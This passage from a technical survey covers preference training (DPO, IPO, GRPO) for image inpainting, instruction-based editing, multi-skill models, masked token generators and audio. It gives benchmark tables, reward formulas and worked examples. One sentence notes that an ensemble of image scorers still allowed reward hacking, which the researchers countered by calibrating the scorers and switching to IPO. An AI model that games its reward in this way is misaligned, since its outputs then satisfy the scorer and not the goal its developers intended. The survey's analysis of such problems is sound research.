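Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, kept the ordinary DPO loss and varied the scorer used to pick the training pairs. They generated candidates from different random seeds, used one of nine public scorers to select the best and worst, and trained two inpainting models on the pairs. The table gives GPT-4's scores for the results on BrushBench and EditBench.

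| Judge that chose the pairs | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Random choice | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| HPS v2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| Ensemble of scorers | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

The best single judge depends on the generator. HPS v2 gives higher scores to bright, intricate and vivid images, while PickScore tends the other way. BrushNet's images are already vivid, so training on PickScore rankings corrects them, and it even lowered BrushNet's HPS v2 score. FLUX.1 Fill produces plainer images and gains more from HPS v2. An ensemble came close to the better of these two judges in three of the four columns, so it is a sensible default for a developer who does not know how vivid a generator's images tend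 to be.

The ensemble still allowed some reward hacking, so Yuan and colleagues calibrated the scorers against one another and replaced DPO with IPO, a related loss with a finite target for the margin. They also report that the approach transferred to object removal, where the new background has to be plausible rather than eye-catching.

Editing from a written instruction is harder to judge because the model has to make the requested change and leave everything else as it was, but a preference label covers both at once. Suppose the instruction is to make a shirt red. One image has a red shirt and a slightly different face, and the other has the original face and a shirt that is still partly blue. If a person prefers the first, DPO raises the likelihood of the whole image, including the altered face.

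Scoring each criterion separately avoids this. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* lists EditScore as a structured reward that scores several criteria, and ThinkRL-Edit as a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the change and what should stay the same. BideDPO keeps preference pairs but separates the preference for following the text from the preference for following the reference image, which can help when the two conflict.

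*SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) takes the lowest mark instead of an average. A vision-language model marks how fully the edit follows the instruction, how well the changed area fits in, overall quality, preservation of the rest and, where relevant, the edited text:

R_edit = min( R_instruction, R_execution, R_quality, R_preservation, R_text )

An edit with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 averages 0.75, which is higher than an edit that scores 0.7 on every criterion. Using the minimum score as the reward reverses that order, 0.3 against 0.7, so a model cannot make up for a badly edited face with a well-edited shirt. The drawback is that a single incorrect score can determine the reward, and improvements on the other criteria do not increase it.

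### Several skills in one model

SenseNova-U1.5 is an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, generates them and edits them. Its developers feared that the rewards would conflict if they trained every skill at once, so they trained separate experts for aesthetics, lettering, infographics and editing. They then merged the four experts by on-policy distillation, the method Qwen used for generation and editing.

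Some skills conflict even within one expert. Training on visual preference alone can make lettering less legible, so the aesthetics expert alternated between a preference scorer and a reward for correct text. With g_k for the number of times that word k should appear and o_k for the number of times a text recogniser finds it, the text reward is

R_text accuracy = Σ_k min(g_k, o_k) / Σ_k max(g_k, o_k)

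If a poster should read "SUMMER SALE" but contains "SALE" twice, the reward is 2/3. The team used either this reward or the preference score for each prompt, rather than adding them, because the two have different scales.

Although the 2026 model relied mainly on reinforcement learning, its infographics expert also used DPO. The expert's training began with GRPO for accurate text, continued with DPO on about 120,000 preference pairs for overall visual quality, and ended with GRPO alternating between text and aesthetics.

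The finished model scored 4.59 out of 5 on ImgEdit, an editing benchmark, compared with 3.90 for its predecessor, SenseNova-U1. Accuracy on long Chinese texts rose from 0.962 to 0.989. Variety fell slightly, from 0.166 to 0.159 on English prompts and from 0.176 to 0.165 on Chinese ones. In question answering, the model's score fell from 75.8 to 73.6 on a visual mathematics test but rose from 81.4 to 86.7 on a general knowledge test.

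These changes don't isolate the effect of preference training, because the new model also has a different image decoder and was trained on about 59 million more image-text pairs. The changes in question answering probably come from earlier training stages, since the final distillation froze the part of the network that handles understanding.

It is also unclear whether separate experts were necessary. One image generator trained with DiffusionNFT on five rewards nearly matched the specialists in object accuracy and lettering. But *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes cases where improving one person's likeness in a picture made another person's worse. Separate training seems most useful when the tasks need different data and sampling settings, as generation and editing do.

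### Generators that produce tokens

A generator that writes tokens one at a time, such as Janus-Pro, can use the original DPO loss. A masked generator starts with every token hidden and reveals many at once, so it needs a stand-in for the likelihood, as image diffusion models do.

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, give the usual training loss for masked text generators such as LLaDA. Training hides each token with probability t and asks the model to restore the hidden ones:

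ℓ(x) = −E [ (1/t) · Σ over hidden tokens of log p( token | visible tokens, c ) ]

This is an ELBO with its sign reversed, so it can take the place of the denoising error in DPO:

L = −E log σ( β · { [ ℓ_ref(x_w) − ℓ(x_w) ] − [ ℓ_ref(x_l) − ℓ(x_l) ] } )

The difficulty is that the estimate for the same text and model has high variance, because it depends on the draw of t. Consider a text of 100 tokens. At t = 0.1, about 10 tokens are hidden, and with plenty of context the loss might be only 0.2 on each, which gives an estimate of 10 · 0.2 / 0.1 = 20. At t = 0.9, about 90 are hidden and the loss might be 2 on each, which gives 90 · 2 / 0.9 = 200.

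DPO is sensitive to this noise because it combines four such estimates through subtraction and passes the result through a sigmoid. Suppose the policy is still identical to the reference model, but training happens to evaluate one at t = 0.1 and the other at t = 0.9. At β = 0.1, the text's implicit reward would be 18 or −18 instead of zero, so the pair would have almost no weight or almost full weight for reasons unrelated to preference.

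Using the same masks for the policy and the reference model eliminates this error at the start of training, and averaging over several masks reduces it later on. V-GRPO's shared noise and evenly spread noise levels serve the same purpose for images. Winning and losing images of the same size have the same number of tokens, so they can share masks too, whereas winning and losing texts usually differ in length.

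Reinforcement learning can avoid the ELBO by using the probabilities of individual steps. When the share of hidden tokens falls from t to s, the standard process reveals each hidden token with probability (t − s)/t, which is 20% for a step from 0.5 to 0.4. The model's contribution to the step's probability is the product of its probabilities for the revealed tokens. DPO can also use step probabilities, as in the dFlowGRPO comparison.

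### How much carries over

| Output | Judge | Objective | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound effects, Tango 2 | CLAP | Diffusion-DPO | Human relevance rating 3.77 → 4.07 |
| Music, MR-FlowDPO | Three automatic scorers | DPO on velocity errors | Wins exceed losses by 25 points |
| Inpainting, BrushNet | Ensemble of image scorers | DPO | GPT-4 score 79.4 → 82.2 |
| Editing, SenseNova-U1.5 | Lowest of up to five marks | Reinforcement learning, then distillation | ImgEdit 3.90 → 4.59, with other changes |

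The DPO loss carries over to these models almost unchanged. Tango 2 took β = 2,000 from the original Diffusion-DPO experiments on images, and MR-FlowDPO used the same value. The judges needed far more work, such as altered descriptions for sound effects and a cap on HuBERT's score for music. For 3D and editing, a developer must also decide what to show the judge, because a single finished picture leaves out the other views of a 3D object or the original photograph behind an edit.

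It is much less certain whether DPO is the best choice for these outputs. Tango 2, MR-FlowDPO and SenseNova-U1.5 do not compare DPO with reinforcement learning using the same generator and judge, and the equaliser study does not involve a sound generator. The listening tests are also too small to rank methods that perform similarly.
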